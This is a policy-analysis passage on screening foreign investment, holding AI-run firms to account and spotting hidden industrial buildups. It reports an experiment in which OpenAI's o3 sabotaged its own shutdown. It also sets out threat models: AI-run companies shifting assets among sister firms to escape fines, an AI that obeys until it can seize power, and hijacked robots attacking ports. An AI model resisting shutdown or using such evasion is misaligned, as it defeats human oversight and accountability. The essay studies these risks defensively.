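The small number of prohibitions understates the effect of American screening. Buyers withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, often because they needed more time to discuss conditions. In seven cases, buyers abandoned the deal after CFIUS either found no adequate conditions or proposed conditions they would not accept.

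CFIUS attached conditions or other measures to 12% of notices in 2025, compared with 23% in 2022, according to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*. These measures can restrict contact between a firm and its foreign investor, or install a government-approved security officer. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. At that rate, one visit per agreement or condition would take almost six years. The agencies also rely on audits and company reports.

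Unreported deals matter most for hidden ownership. CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases in 2025 from tips, news articles, commercial databases and classified intelligence. It investigated 90, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. Most of the rest were probably harmless or outside its powers. Its figures cannot include a purchase through a domestic nominee that nobody suspected, so they do not show what share of hidden foreign buyers it catches.

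Each year US intelligence agencies also examine whether any country or company has a coordinated strategy to buy American firms with critical technologies. They look for buyers acting together, and in 2025 the search covered 166 filings. The conclusion is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how well the method works.

### When nobody buys the firm

Suppose an American robot maker with American shareholders puts an AI agent in charge of its factories. CFIUS would have no foreign buyer to review. The EU regulation would not apply to an equivalent European firm either, because it covers only investments in which a foreign investor provides capital. It would probably not cover a foreign company that only supplied the agent, even if the contract gave that company great influence.

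The British act comes closer because it does not depend on nationality. But a "person" must still acquire a right or interest in the firm or asset. An AI agent is not a legal person, and if the firm runs the agent on its own computers, nobody else acquires anything. If a software provider's contract let it direct the firm's machines, the government could perhaps argue that the provider had gained control of an asset, though this would stretch a law written mainly for purchases.

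Screening also misses much of the growth that could matter in a fast buildup, because a firm that builds new factories with its own profits does not acquire another company. Even when a foreign investor builds a plant in the EU, the regulation lets member states decide whether to screen it.

To cover AI-run firms, a law would need a trigger other than a purchase. It could adapt the American list of important matters, so that a firm had to report when an AI agent started deciding which contracts to sign or which plants to close. This would work when the board explicitly handed over those decisions, but an implicit handoff has no date, so the law would have to require regular reports instead.

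One new American rule already applies without an acquisition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The restriction depends on who uses the machines remotely, regardless of who owns the data centre. A similar rule could cover remotely directed factories, but this one still depends on where the user is headquartered.

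Without nationality as a filter, the number of cases could become unmanageable. If 20,000 British firms reported handing decisions to AI agents in one year, the screening unit would receive about 15 times as many filings as it does now. At the current rate of 4.4%, it would call in 880 of them for closer review. A law could limit the caseload by covering only large plants or dual-use production, but someone could then divide a buildup among many small firms.

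Some critics consider even the present system too burdensome. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act Annual Report 2025-26* finds that the rise in British filings reinforces concerns that the regime is too broad and delays the start of reviews. The UK received about 147 filings for every final order it issued. Screening may also deter an unknown number of dangerous buyers, who would not appear in these figures. The British government has proposed requiring fewer notifications for AI and more for data centres, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

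Other critics see protectionism in investment screening. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the purchase of US Steel by Nippon Steel, a company from an allied country. In June President Trump allowed it, under an agreement that gave the government a special share with veto rights. Since the buyer was the same, security alone is unlikely to explain both decisions. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's \$2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Wingtech accuses Nexperia's court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors.

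A rule for domestic AI-run firms would remove the bias against foreigners, but it could create a bias against AI-run firms. Established companies with human managers would have a commercial reason to demand strict reviews of AI-run competitors, even harmless ones.

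## Proposals for tying AI-run firms to a known controller

A group of AI-run firms would defeat most screening rules if it formed new companies faster than regulators could close old ones. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call such firms machine corporations and expect them to push humans out of power if they gain legal rights. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, recounts one of their scenarios, in which thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can reach to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Nobody can go to prison, so the worst penalty is a fine or the loss of one company.

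Moving the assets also weakens the fine. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a company $G$, that a court imposes a fine $F$ with probability $p$, and that the company holds assets $A$. A company that cares only about money breaks the rule if

$$G>p\,\min(F,A).$$

A company that could gain \$1 million by breaking a rule, with a 40% chance of a \$5 million fine, would obey if it had enough assets to pay, because it would expect to pay \$2 million on average. If it kept only \$500,000 and its sister companies held the rest, it would expect to pay only \$200,000 and would break the rule.

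The scenario is hypothetical, but firms run by people already do much of this. For example, after media reports drew attention to the tanker manager Gatik, its fleet moved to new companies. AI would mainly make such transfers cheaper and faster.

### A human in control of every company

Hoel and Aguirre want a human in control of every AI system, a register of these systems, and decisions that people can read in court. Markovic would require every company formed or doing business in a country to name at least one person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. Each AI agent would carry an identifier, like a licence plate, that links it to a human supervisor.

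Hoel and Aguirre's rule resembles Andres Knobel's minimum-human rule, which requires an accountable human in every company. Either rule would outlaw a company with no human behind it. But someone can be accountable without being in control, for instance by signing the forms and agreeing to pay the fines. Hoel and Aguirre's rule is more useful for attribution because it requires the named person to be able to direct the firm.

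*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that courts already trace an AI system's actions to a legal person, and through it to humans. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. Since January 2026, Californian law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that it caused the harm on its own. These rules work once a court can reach a defendant, which the Marshall Islands group is designed to prevent.

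Readable reasoning would help prosecutors, who often have to establish what a company's staff intended. In an AI-run firm, the evidence of intent would be in the agents' reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. At a minute each, a million documents would take one person more than eight working years to read, so investigators would need AI to search the logs. Even a readable log may not include the real reason for a decision. Hoel and Aguirre would ban reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm.

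### Which human, and which AI

It is hard to say exactly what the register should list. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary accident in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out a cluster of small agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

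Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. Thin identity connects an AI's act to the human behind it, much as banks must connect an account to a customer. Thick identity establishes which AI agent acted, where an agent is a collection of software with stable, coherent goals. They think the law needs both, because the humans may be out of reach, bankrupt or unable to foresee what their agents will do. In those cases, a fine has to fall on an agent that will change its behaviour in response.

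They explain thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame when Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and hand over her assets to Betty before a court can take them. A court must treat them as two people in the first case and one in the second. The forty robot buyers pose the same problem, since their capacity counts as one holding only if they share a plan.

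It is hard to tell which case applies to AI agents. Copies may have different memories, agents from different developers may work as a unit, and developers can replace a model's parts one by one. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about what happens to their copies. One change of wording is weak evidence for this, since it may only have made the shutdown more prominent.

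### The algorithmic corporation

One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that AI agents would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

Founders of an A-corp would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with land in many places. This is stricter than most existing registers, where a sale is valid even if nobody reports it and any penalty for not reporting comes later. A buyer who stayed off the record would not own the A-corp and could not ask a court to enforce the purchase. However, a nominee could still hold the A-corp on someone else's instructions.

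Every act of an A-corp needs a digital certificate. The human owner gives a cryptographic key to an AI manager, which can then do anything the company can legally do. The manager can issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. A token might let an agent inspect equipment but not change it, or spend up to \$100. A bank or supplier checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but doesn't need to know whether this is the same agent it dealt with before.

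After an accident, an investigator can trace the token that authorised the act through the chain of permissions to the manager's key, and from there to the company and its owner. The company cannot blame a rogue agent, because anything done with its certificate is legally its own act. Similar keys already protect email accounts and bank transfers.

A-corps would have limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to use them. Courts could still hold owners liable if the owners had given the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter liability if experience shows it is needed. They also conclude that voluntary adoption will not be enough and that governments will eventually have to require the A-corp form.

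The record shows which key someone used, but not who gave the orders. If the owner's hidden principal orders a purchase by private message to the AI manager, the manager signs for it and the record leads to the owner rather than to the principal. An investigator would need the manager's instructions as well as its signatures.

### From scarce resources to a stable identity

The certificate mainly solves the problem of thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives, which avoids the philosophical question of where one AI ends and another begins. An agent with any goal needs resources, above all computing power to run on. If A-corps hold those resources, the AIs in charge of an A-corp have a strong reason to guard its keys. They will give broad powers only to agents that share their goals and audit the rest, because an agent with other goals could spend the company's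 money on its own projects or commit crimes for which the company is liable.

Some managers will get this wrong, and their companies will waste money, lose to competitors and eventually run out of computing power. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those that pursue coherent goals, whatever agents they contain. Such a company would obey the law even if none of its agents cared about the law, since a fine would leave it with less to spend on its goals.

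The argument makes sense for companies in ordinary competition, but selection takes time. In an economy that doubles every year, a badly run A-corp could do a lot of damage before it failed. A disciplined company with a hostile goal could also survive, because selection favors coherence rather than good intentions.

A larger gap in the A-corp scheme is that AIs have a reason to keep agents with different goals out of their company, but no matching reason to keep all agents with the same goals inside it. One AI could control forty A-corps and not care which of them succeeded. Arbel and colleagues state that their scheme can govern agents that care about their copies as long as the copies are in the same A-corp. They expect the costs of registering and funding each company to discourage splitting, and point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But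 shipowners commonly put each ship in its own company, which suggests that these costs may not be enough to discourage splitting.

Sudden betrayal is a harder problem. An AI might obey for as long as courts could punish it and stop once it was strong enough to ignore them. An AI's appetite for resources usually counts as a danger, since almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire more, and Arbel and colleagues respond that the same need gives the law something to take away. This deters ordinary wrongdoing better than an attempt to seize power. If success is worth $V$ to the AI, failure costs it all its assets $A$, and the chance of success is $q$, the attempt pays when

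$$qV>(1-q)A.$$

If the prize is worth 100 times the assets at risk, about a 1% chance of success is enough to make the gamble worthwhile. Against this threat, A-corps would be useful mainly for their records, which might show one owner or one set of keys accumulating unusual capacity beforehand.

Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI-run firms take over more of the economy, might happen without anyone committing an offence. Human ownership offers some protection, because the profits belong to people who can spend them or replace the manager. But an A-corp's owner has no duty to understand its decisions, so the register could be accurate even as fewer people knew what the companies were doing.

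### Identifiers for agents and companies

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed putting identifiers on the AI itself, one for each instance, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it, and an investigator would know whom to contact after an incident. Arbel and colleagues consider this a possible solution to thin identity but not to thick identity. Two instances with different identifiers may still be pursuing the same goal.

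Legal entity identifiers, GLEIF's worldwide company codes, have a digital version that lets a company's representative sign a document and prove which company they act for and in what role. An AI agent could carry a similar credential. The ordinary codes also link many companies to the parent company that includes them in its accounts, but not to the people who control that parent.

Identifiers of both kinds make honest firms easier to check. Whether they catch dishonest firms depends on what happens to a firm without an identifier. If banks, cloud providers and parts suppliers refuse to deal with it, it has to obtain an identifier or operate without their goods and services.

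### How each proposal handles evasion

| Proposal | Paid human figurehead | Company formed abroad | Honest owner who no longer decides | One AI behind many certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-human rule | Fails unless officials test for real control | Covers it only if it operates in the country | Breached only if the rule demands real control, and hard to prove | Not covered |
| Algorithmic corporation | Lists the figurehead as owner | Works if banks and cloud providers insist on certificates | Allowed | Works only if the copies stay in one company |
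| Agent identifiers | May list the figurehead as supervisor | Work if the firm's customers and suppliers demand them | Not covered | Help if they reveal one operator behind many agents |
| Company identifiers | Not covered | Work across borders | Not covered | Link the firms only if their accounts do |

**A paid figurehead** is the simplest way around any rule that requires a human. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how to prevent it. Capping the number of companies one person can answer for would help somewhat. With a cap of five, a group of 2,000 companies would need 400 people. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of talking to an outsider, the chance that at least one did so would be about 98%. But at \$10,000 a year each, they would cost \$4 million, which a large group could afford, and they would have little to reveal if they knew nothing about the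 business. Officials could also visit without notice and ask the named person to change the agent's instructions or stop a machine. Payment records are the best evidence, because someone has to pay the figurehead and the firm's computing bills.

Incorporation abroad is a serious problem for these proposals when a firm sells software, but less so when it runs a factory, which has to stand on some country's land. The host government can demand a certificate or a responsible human from whoever operates the plant, wherever the company is registered. If the host is helping to hide the plant, as the Soviet Union did for Germany at Lipetsk, outsiders have to rely on the firm's dealings elsewhere. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut machine corporations off from banks, while Arbel and colleagues would make access to American markets and computing power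 conditional on compliance. Outsiders would need to watch payments and cloud bills. Both measures are less effective against a group that trades mostly with itself and owns its servers.

Exposing false names does not help when the named owner is genuine but has stopped making decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, suggests that owners write duties of loyalty and care into the AI manager's contract, reserve certain matters for their own approval and keep the power to remove it. Having to pay for harm to others would give owners a reason to monitor the AI. This could slow an implicit handoff, but owners can still approve the reserved matters without reading them. Of the four records, only decision logs are likely to reveal this, for instance by showing how long the owner spent on each proposal and how many the owner changed. Payments, computing bills and electricity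 use would look the same whether or not the owner reviewed the proposals.

When one AI holds the certificates of many firms, each firm's paperwork may be in order. A computing provider is in the best position to notice the common control, because it may see one account paying for all the firms, or agents for supposedly separate firms using the same memory. Using the same model is not enough to show common control, since thousands of unrelated customers may rent it. If the group runs its own servers, electricity use might reveal them, but the evidence would be weak because a server room that draws one megawatt inside a factory that draws 20 looks much like another production line. Decision logs would be better evidence if they showed an agent at one firm acting on information that only another firm had.

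### Making AI-run firms legal or forbidding them

Supporters of a legal form argue that AI agents will run businesses anyway, so governments should be able to see them. Salib and Goldstein had already argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI systems some rights could make humans safer. *How to Count AIs* opposes Lynn LoPucki, whose *Algorithmic Entities* it cites as a case for banning algorithm-run businesses because they would mostly serve crime.

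A legal form for AI-run firms could make hostile ones easier to detect by separating out the honest ones. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-run firms, ten of them hostile, and nothing distinguishes them. An investigator who picks one at random has a 1% chance of finding a hostile firm. If 95% of the honest firms register and the hostile ones do not, about 60 unregistered firms remain and the chance rises to 17%. This works only if the investigator can tell which unregistered firms are run by AI. A hostile firm could also register with a figurehead as its owner and pass for an honest one.

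Opponents doubt that governments could keep control of what they had created. Companies have gained many of the rights of persons over the centuries, and Hoel (2026) warns in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI running a company would inherit them, including the right to spend money on elections. It could then use that money to campaign for more rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues, however, that the state's power to dissolve a company is already an off-switch. That is true of a single company, but if there are thousands of sister companies, dissolving one removes only its name from the register while the software and most of the assets stay in use elsewhere.

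The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The poll is not independent support for Aguirre's paper, because he is president of the institute, which campaigns against AI personhood. The question was about rights for AI systems, and voters might answer differently about a company that AI runs and a human owns.

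At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but this does little about AI-run firms, because an ordinary company can let software make its decisions. A ban on AI management would go further, but many honest firms might respond by keeping a human manager who approves whatever the AI proposes, which would make them look like hostile firms from outside. Hoel and Aguirre's rule avoids some of this by letting AI do the work as long as a human really controls the firm. An investigator would learn more from this than from the name of an A-corp's owner, but officials would have to check control firm by firm, whereas a bank's computer can check a certificate instantly.

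## Does attribution give better warning than measurement?

Certificates, registers and inspections all take staff time. A defender who cannot check every firm has to choose between watching how fast capacity grows and finding out who directs it. The argument for putting attribution first has four premises:

1. In a boom, growth in capacity is weak evidence of a threat.
2. The danger depends on how much capacity one party can direct to one end.
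3. Investigators can find out who is in control in time and with few errors.
4. Knowing the controller lets defenders act.

If growth still stood out during a boom, measurement alone might give enough warning. If investigators could not identify the controller, or could not act on what they found, attribution would give no practical warning, even though it would still matter in theory.

### What each signal is worth

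An example with invented numbers shows how the two signals compare. Suppose there are 10,000 clusters of firms like the forty robot buyers. The firms in each cluster are separate on record but share enough suppliers or sites that one party might be directing them all. In 100 of the clusters (1%), someone is hiding a dangerous buildup.

Fast growth is visible in 95% of the buildups. In a boom it is also visible in 80% of the innocent clusters, so the chance that a fast-growing cluster is a buildup is

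$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.80}\approx 1.2\%.$$

The observer's estimate started at 1% and has barely changed. In a stable economy, where only 5% of innocent clusters grow that fast, the same observation would raise it to 16%.

Now the observer looks for undisclosed common direction, where one party directs all the firms in a cluster without telling the authorities. Investigators find it in 50% of the buildups and 2% of the innocent clusters. A cluster where they find it has a 20% chance of being a buildup. But if 30% of innocent clusters also have an undisclosed director, the chance is only 1.7%.

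| Signal | Buildups flagged (of 100) | Innocent clusters flagged (of 9,900) | Chance that a flagged cluster is a buildup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in a stable economy | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Fast growth in a boom | 95 | 7,920 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed common direction, rare among innocent firms | 50 | 198 | 20% |
| Undisclosed common direction, common among innocent firms | 50 | 2,970 | 1.7% |

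The false alarms account for nearly all of the difference. If $g$ is the share of innocent clusters that grow fast and $a$ is the share with undisclosed common direction, finding common direction tells the observer more than seeing growth when

$$\frac{0.50}{a}>\frac{0.95}{g},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a<0.53\,g.$$

In the boom, attribution gives better warning than measurement as long as fewer than 42% of innocent clusters have a hidden director. In the stable economy the limit is 2.6%, so attribution has little or no advantage there.

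Attribution also misses half of the buildups in this example, while growth misses only one in twenty. In the boom, however, growth flags 8,015 of the 10,000 clusters, more than the observer can respond to. Combining the two signals helps more in the stable economy than in the boom. If growth and hidden direction are independent within each group, a cluster with both has an 83% chance of being a buildup in the stable economy but a 23% chance in the boom, barely more than with hidden direction alone.

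AI could make unintentionally hidden direction of firms much more common. Thousands of firms might hand their decisions to the same few AI services without thinking to report it, and the Australian batteries already behaved somewhat like a single holding. The 30% case might therefore be the realistic one during the same boom that makes growth uninformative.

However, a disclosure rule could reduce these false alarms, much as registration could for AI-run firms. If nine in ten of those innocent clusters declared who directs them, the false alarm rate would fall from 30% to 3%, and the chance of a buildup given the signal would again be about 14%. There is no similar way to reduce false alarms from growth, short of slowing the economy.

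### Does growth still show intent?

Warning analysts have had good reason to watch capacity. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) writes that an extraordinary military buildup is often "the single most important and valid indication of intent", because states seldom pay for one without expecting to use it. She gives the example of the spring of 1944, when the German high command could hardly have looked at the Allied force in Britain and concluded that there was no plan to invade.

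This inference depends on cost. An army earns nothing while it waits, so whoever pays for it must want it for something, but a robot factory in a boom pays for itself by selling robots, which is reason enough to build it. The premise that growth is weak evidence is therefore most convincing for general-purpose machines. It fails for things with no civilian market, such as Germany's warplanes in the 1930s.

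Measurement can also reveal growth that makes no commercial sense. Robots might leave a factory and never reach a customer, or a plant might have far more power than its sales could explain. To avoid attention, whoever was hiding a buildup would have to sell much of what they made, which would slow the buildup.

The boom may not happen, either. If growth is as slow as in Jones and Tonetti's baseline, a plant that doubles within a year will remain unusual, and the 16% result is the relevant one.

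Still, industrial growth was a doubtful signal even during the Cold War. American agencies listed steps that an enemy might take before attacking, and they eventually dropped some of the slowest. Grabo gives the example of a programme to build many new submarines. She considers its relevance to a later war questionable at best. Such a programme makes an attack possible years later, but it doesn't show that anyone has decided to attack.

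Counting is also less reliable than it looks. According to Grabo, most estimates probably counted at most half of the troops China had in Manchuria before its November 1950 offensive, while American estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s were much too high. Rapid growth would add another error by making counts out of date. If capacity doubles every year, a perfect count is 29% too low six months later.

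### How much one party can direct

Forty unconnected owners with 250 robots each are unlikely to attack anything together, but one party with 10,000 could. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) make a similar point about new technology in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper. A capability the United States already has can become a strategic concern when a rival acquires it.

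They also write that some technologies cause so much change that "the actors matter less, and the impact matters more", and that the disruption may come without anyone intending it. In gradual disempowerment, for example, an investigator looking for one controller might find none. The premise holds for an attack or a seizure of power, but not for harms that many parties cause separately.

Another objection is that capacity limits the harm machines can do, whoever controls them. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper on robots that could run very capable AI, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) observe that a hacked Roomba can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid, and they recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. If all the machines in a cluster could not do serious harm together, it is unnecessary to spend a year finding out who directs them.

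This is a strong argument for measuring, but it is less reassuring when growth is fast. If 100,000 robots were enough for a damaging attack, a party would need to control 2% of a world total of 5 million. After five doublings, the total would be 160 million and the required share only 0.06%. The share would stay at 2% if defenders grew stronger at the same rate as the number of robots. That is plausible in a contest between armed forces, but not when the target is an oil depot that is no better protected than before.

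Knowing who the controller is can also mislead observers who have not measured what the controller has. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Langan Riekhof and Lin recount that the judgment took account of Saddam Hussein's earlier use of such weapons, his record of deception and his obstruction of inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no such programme. Everyone had known that Saddam controlled Iraq, and his record made the false judgment easier to believe.

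### Finding the controller in time

Past cases only partly support the third premise. British intelligence learned of the Khan network's production in Malaysia months before the parts for Libya left the factory, but it was already watching Khan. An observer with 10,000 clusters to examine and no suspect would have a harder task, and would have to decide how much to trust each finding.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chance that various statements were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 58% of the time. Nearly all of them (96%) would have done better if they had been less certain in every answer. They were also especially prone to false positives. An investigator with the same bias would tend to see a single director behind unrelated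 firms.

If only 58% of the findings of common direction were correct, the 20% in the example would fall to about 12%, assuming the mistaken findings are spread randomly among clusters without common direction. Attribution would still be a much better signal than growth in a boom.

Real investigations might do better than this. Friedman's data are quick survey answers rather than the result of months of analysis. He also cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. In his own experiment, two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

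A correct finding about who controls a robot may not stay correct. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a capable robot could be "one software update or hack away" from carrying out an attacker's instructions. Its owner, serial number and place in the warehouse would stay the same. Control could change overnight, whereas the capacity to build robots takes months or years to change. If 5% of clusters changed controllers each month, only 54% of a year-old list of who controls each cluster would still be right. A flaw common to many robots could make most of the list wrong at once.

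Investigators can partly answer this by recording who can give a machine orders as well as who gives them now. The company that signs a robot's software updates probably changes less often than the firm that rents the robot. Defenders can also slow changes of control. Vermeer and colleagues suggest, for example, that robots accept updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station, and that they ignore wireless signals from unauthorised sources. Such rules would keep each finding useful for longer, but they would not stop a hostile party that had taken over the authorised source.

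### Warnings that did not lead to action

Identifying who controls a firm gives a government someone to question, sanction or negotiate with, which measuring a growth rate does not. But in the best-known warning failures, the defenders already knew who the adversary was.

Grabo's main example is the Korean War. American forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October 1950. On 15 November the interagency intelligence committee responsible for such judgments gave what she considers a substantial warning of large-scale Chinese intervention. Nobody halted the advance or prepared defences, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who found that American intelligence produced unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.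 In each case the warning did not fit the policies leaders were pursuing.

The political scientist Richard Betts built a theory on such cases. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that the major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and that reorganising the agencies cannot prevent this. He makes the same argument about surprise attacks in his later book, *Surprise Attack*, where he blames the disbelief of political leaders rather than a lack of warning.

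In her 1987 monograph, Grabo rejects the view that warning failures are inevitable and puts more of the blame on analysis. She writes that the evidence was usually available but analysts misjudged it or did not present it convincingly, and that people can learn to judge and present evidence better. On either account, more information about the adversary would not have been enough. Germany's neighbours similarly knew of its submarine work abroad in the 1920s and did little about it.

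Leaders also have an understandable reason to hesitate. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that a policymaker who acts on a warning that proves wrong faces visible consequences, sometimes including a reputation for raising false alarms. This happened to Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, in 1973. According to a footnote in Betts's article, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October. No attack came in May, and Elazar lost credibility in arguing with intelligence officers. When he was right in October, he could not persuade his colleagues.

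The same could happen to an agency that attributes control well. If each alarm has a 20% chance of being right, four out of five will be false, and the first five investigations have about a one in three chance of all finding nothing. By then people may have stopped listening to the agency, even though its estimates were accurate. Another of Betts's footnotes describes a researcher at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 who denied every year that war was coming and boasted of having been wrong only twice. He was right 96% of the time, but his forecasts were useless as warnings.

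A correct warning can also look like a false alarm, because an attacker who has lost the element of surprise may call off the attack.

A 16% or 20% chance can still justify a response. As when an owner decides whether to replace an AI agent, it depends on how much harm the response would do compared with the harm it would prevent. Grabo thinks that even a 10% estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have led the navy to disperse its fleet. By the same reasoning, a 20% chance of a hidden buildup could justify an unannounced inspection, which takes up a day of an innocent firm's time, but would rarely justify closing the firm.

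Treating every alarm as the worst case is not a solution. Grabo expects that an agency that did so would lose all credibility, and an E-International Relations essay on Betts's theory explains that people become less sensitive to real threats when every threat is treated as genuine.

Some useful responses do not require knowing who is responsible. Governments have sanctioned hundreds of tankers without knowing who ultimately owned them, and a robot with a secure shutdown signal will stop no matter who has been directing it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes judging warnings on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. By that standard, measurement that leads a port to protect its fuel tanks is a partial success, even if nobody learns who might have attacked them.

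### If an AI seizes machines it never owned

Every buildup in the example has a hidden director whom investigators could in principle find beforehand. An AI system, or a person using one, might instead wait for other people to build the machines and then take control of them.

Vermeer and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack of this kind on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, driverless vehicles and drones would carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles blocked the roads and locomotives blocked the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container capacity. It would require a weakness shared by many robots, and those robots would have to be far more capable than a vacuum cleaner.

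An investigator could trace every one of those robots the day before, correctly name each owner and operator, and find no reason for alarm. If most hostile plans worked this way, hidden direction might be present in only 5% of them instead of 50%. Finding it would then raise the estimated probability of a threat from 1% to about 2.5%. Growth figures would give no better warning, because the machines would be part of the ordinary boom.

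This objection is serious for tracing owners, but weaker against attribution in the wider sense, which also covers who could take over many machines at once. If twenty manufacturers each had 50,000 robots and a separate update system, one break-in could reach at most 50,000 robots, but if all twenty rented the same update service, it could reach a million. An observer would therefore need both measurement, to count the robots, and attribution, to identify which service can change their software.

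Such a count would show where a seizure could happen and how large it could be, but not whether anyone was planning one. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to protect than for predicting an attack. By the time control of the machines changed hands, there might be only hours or minutes left to respond.

### Three rules for an observer with a small staff

Returning to the 10,000 clusters, suppose that counting machines is cheap but that the staff can trace only 500 clusters a year. Tracing reveals the hidden director in half of the buildups, as before. The observer could follow one of three rules:

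- **Measure first.** Count everything, then trace clusters that are growing fast.
- **Attribute first.** Trace clusters picked at random, whatever their size or growth.
- **Attribute above a threshold.** Trace only clusters with enough capacity to do serious harm.

For the threshold rule, suppose that 1,000 clusters are large enough and that they include 60 of the 100 buildups.

| Rule | Buildups found in a year, stable economy | Buildups found in a year, boom |
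|---|---|---|
| Measure first | 40 | 3 |
| Attribute first | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attribute above a threshold | 15 | 15 |

Measuring first is clearly best in the stable economy, because only 590 clusters are growing fast and the staff can trace most of them. In the boom, 8,015 are growing fast, so choosing among them is hardly better than choosing at random. Attribution without measurement does badly in both economies despite its good signal, because the staff spend nearly all their time on clusters that are innocent or too small to matter.

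The threshold rule does best in the boom because it measures how much harm a cluster could do, rather than whether its growth looks suspicious. The figure of 60 is a guess, but the rule still finds more buildups in the boom than measuring growth first does, as long as at least 12 of the 100 are among the large clusters.

Vermeer and colleagues apply a similar principle to regulation. They would regulate specialised robots lightly in ordinary settings, and more strictly as robots become more capable or work in more sensitive places. They doubt that audits and inspections could easily keep up with the number of robots, which is a good reason to concentrate on the ones that could do the most damage.

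None of the rules eliminates false alarms. Tracing 500 clusters would also turn up eight to ten innocent ones with an undisclosed director, or 125 to 150 if such arrangements were common.

The threshold also needs constant revision in a boom. If the number of clusters above it doubles every year, staff who can trace half of them in the first year can trace only a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. They could raise the threshold to keep the workload steady, but this is safe only if what they are protecting has become harder to damage.

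A careful planner would try to stay below the threshold. Because the threshold applies to the whole cluster, splitting a buildup into forty firms works only if the observer fails to notice that the firms belong together. Random checks on small clusters would catch few of these buildups. With 40 hidden among the 9,000 small clusters, 50 checks a year would find one about every nine years.

The staff would probably gain more by improving the clusters, for example by checking which firms share suppliers, payment accounts or update services. That requires people who watch different industries and countries to pool their information. Grabo recounts that in 1962 one group of American analysts followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America. Each had part of the evidence about Soviet plans, but they did not connect most of it until after the missiles were in Cuba.
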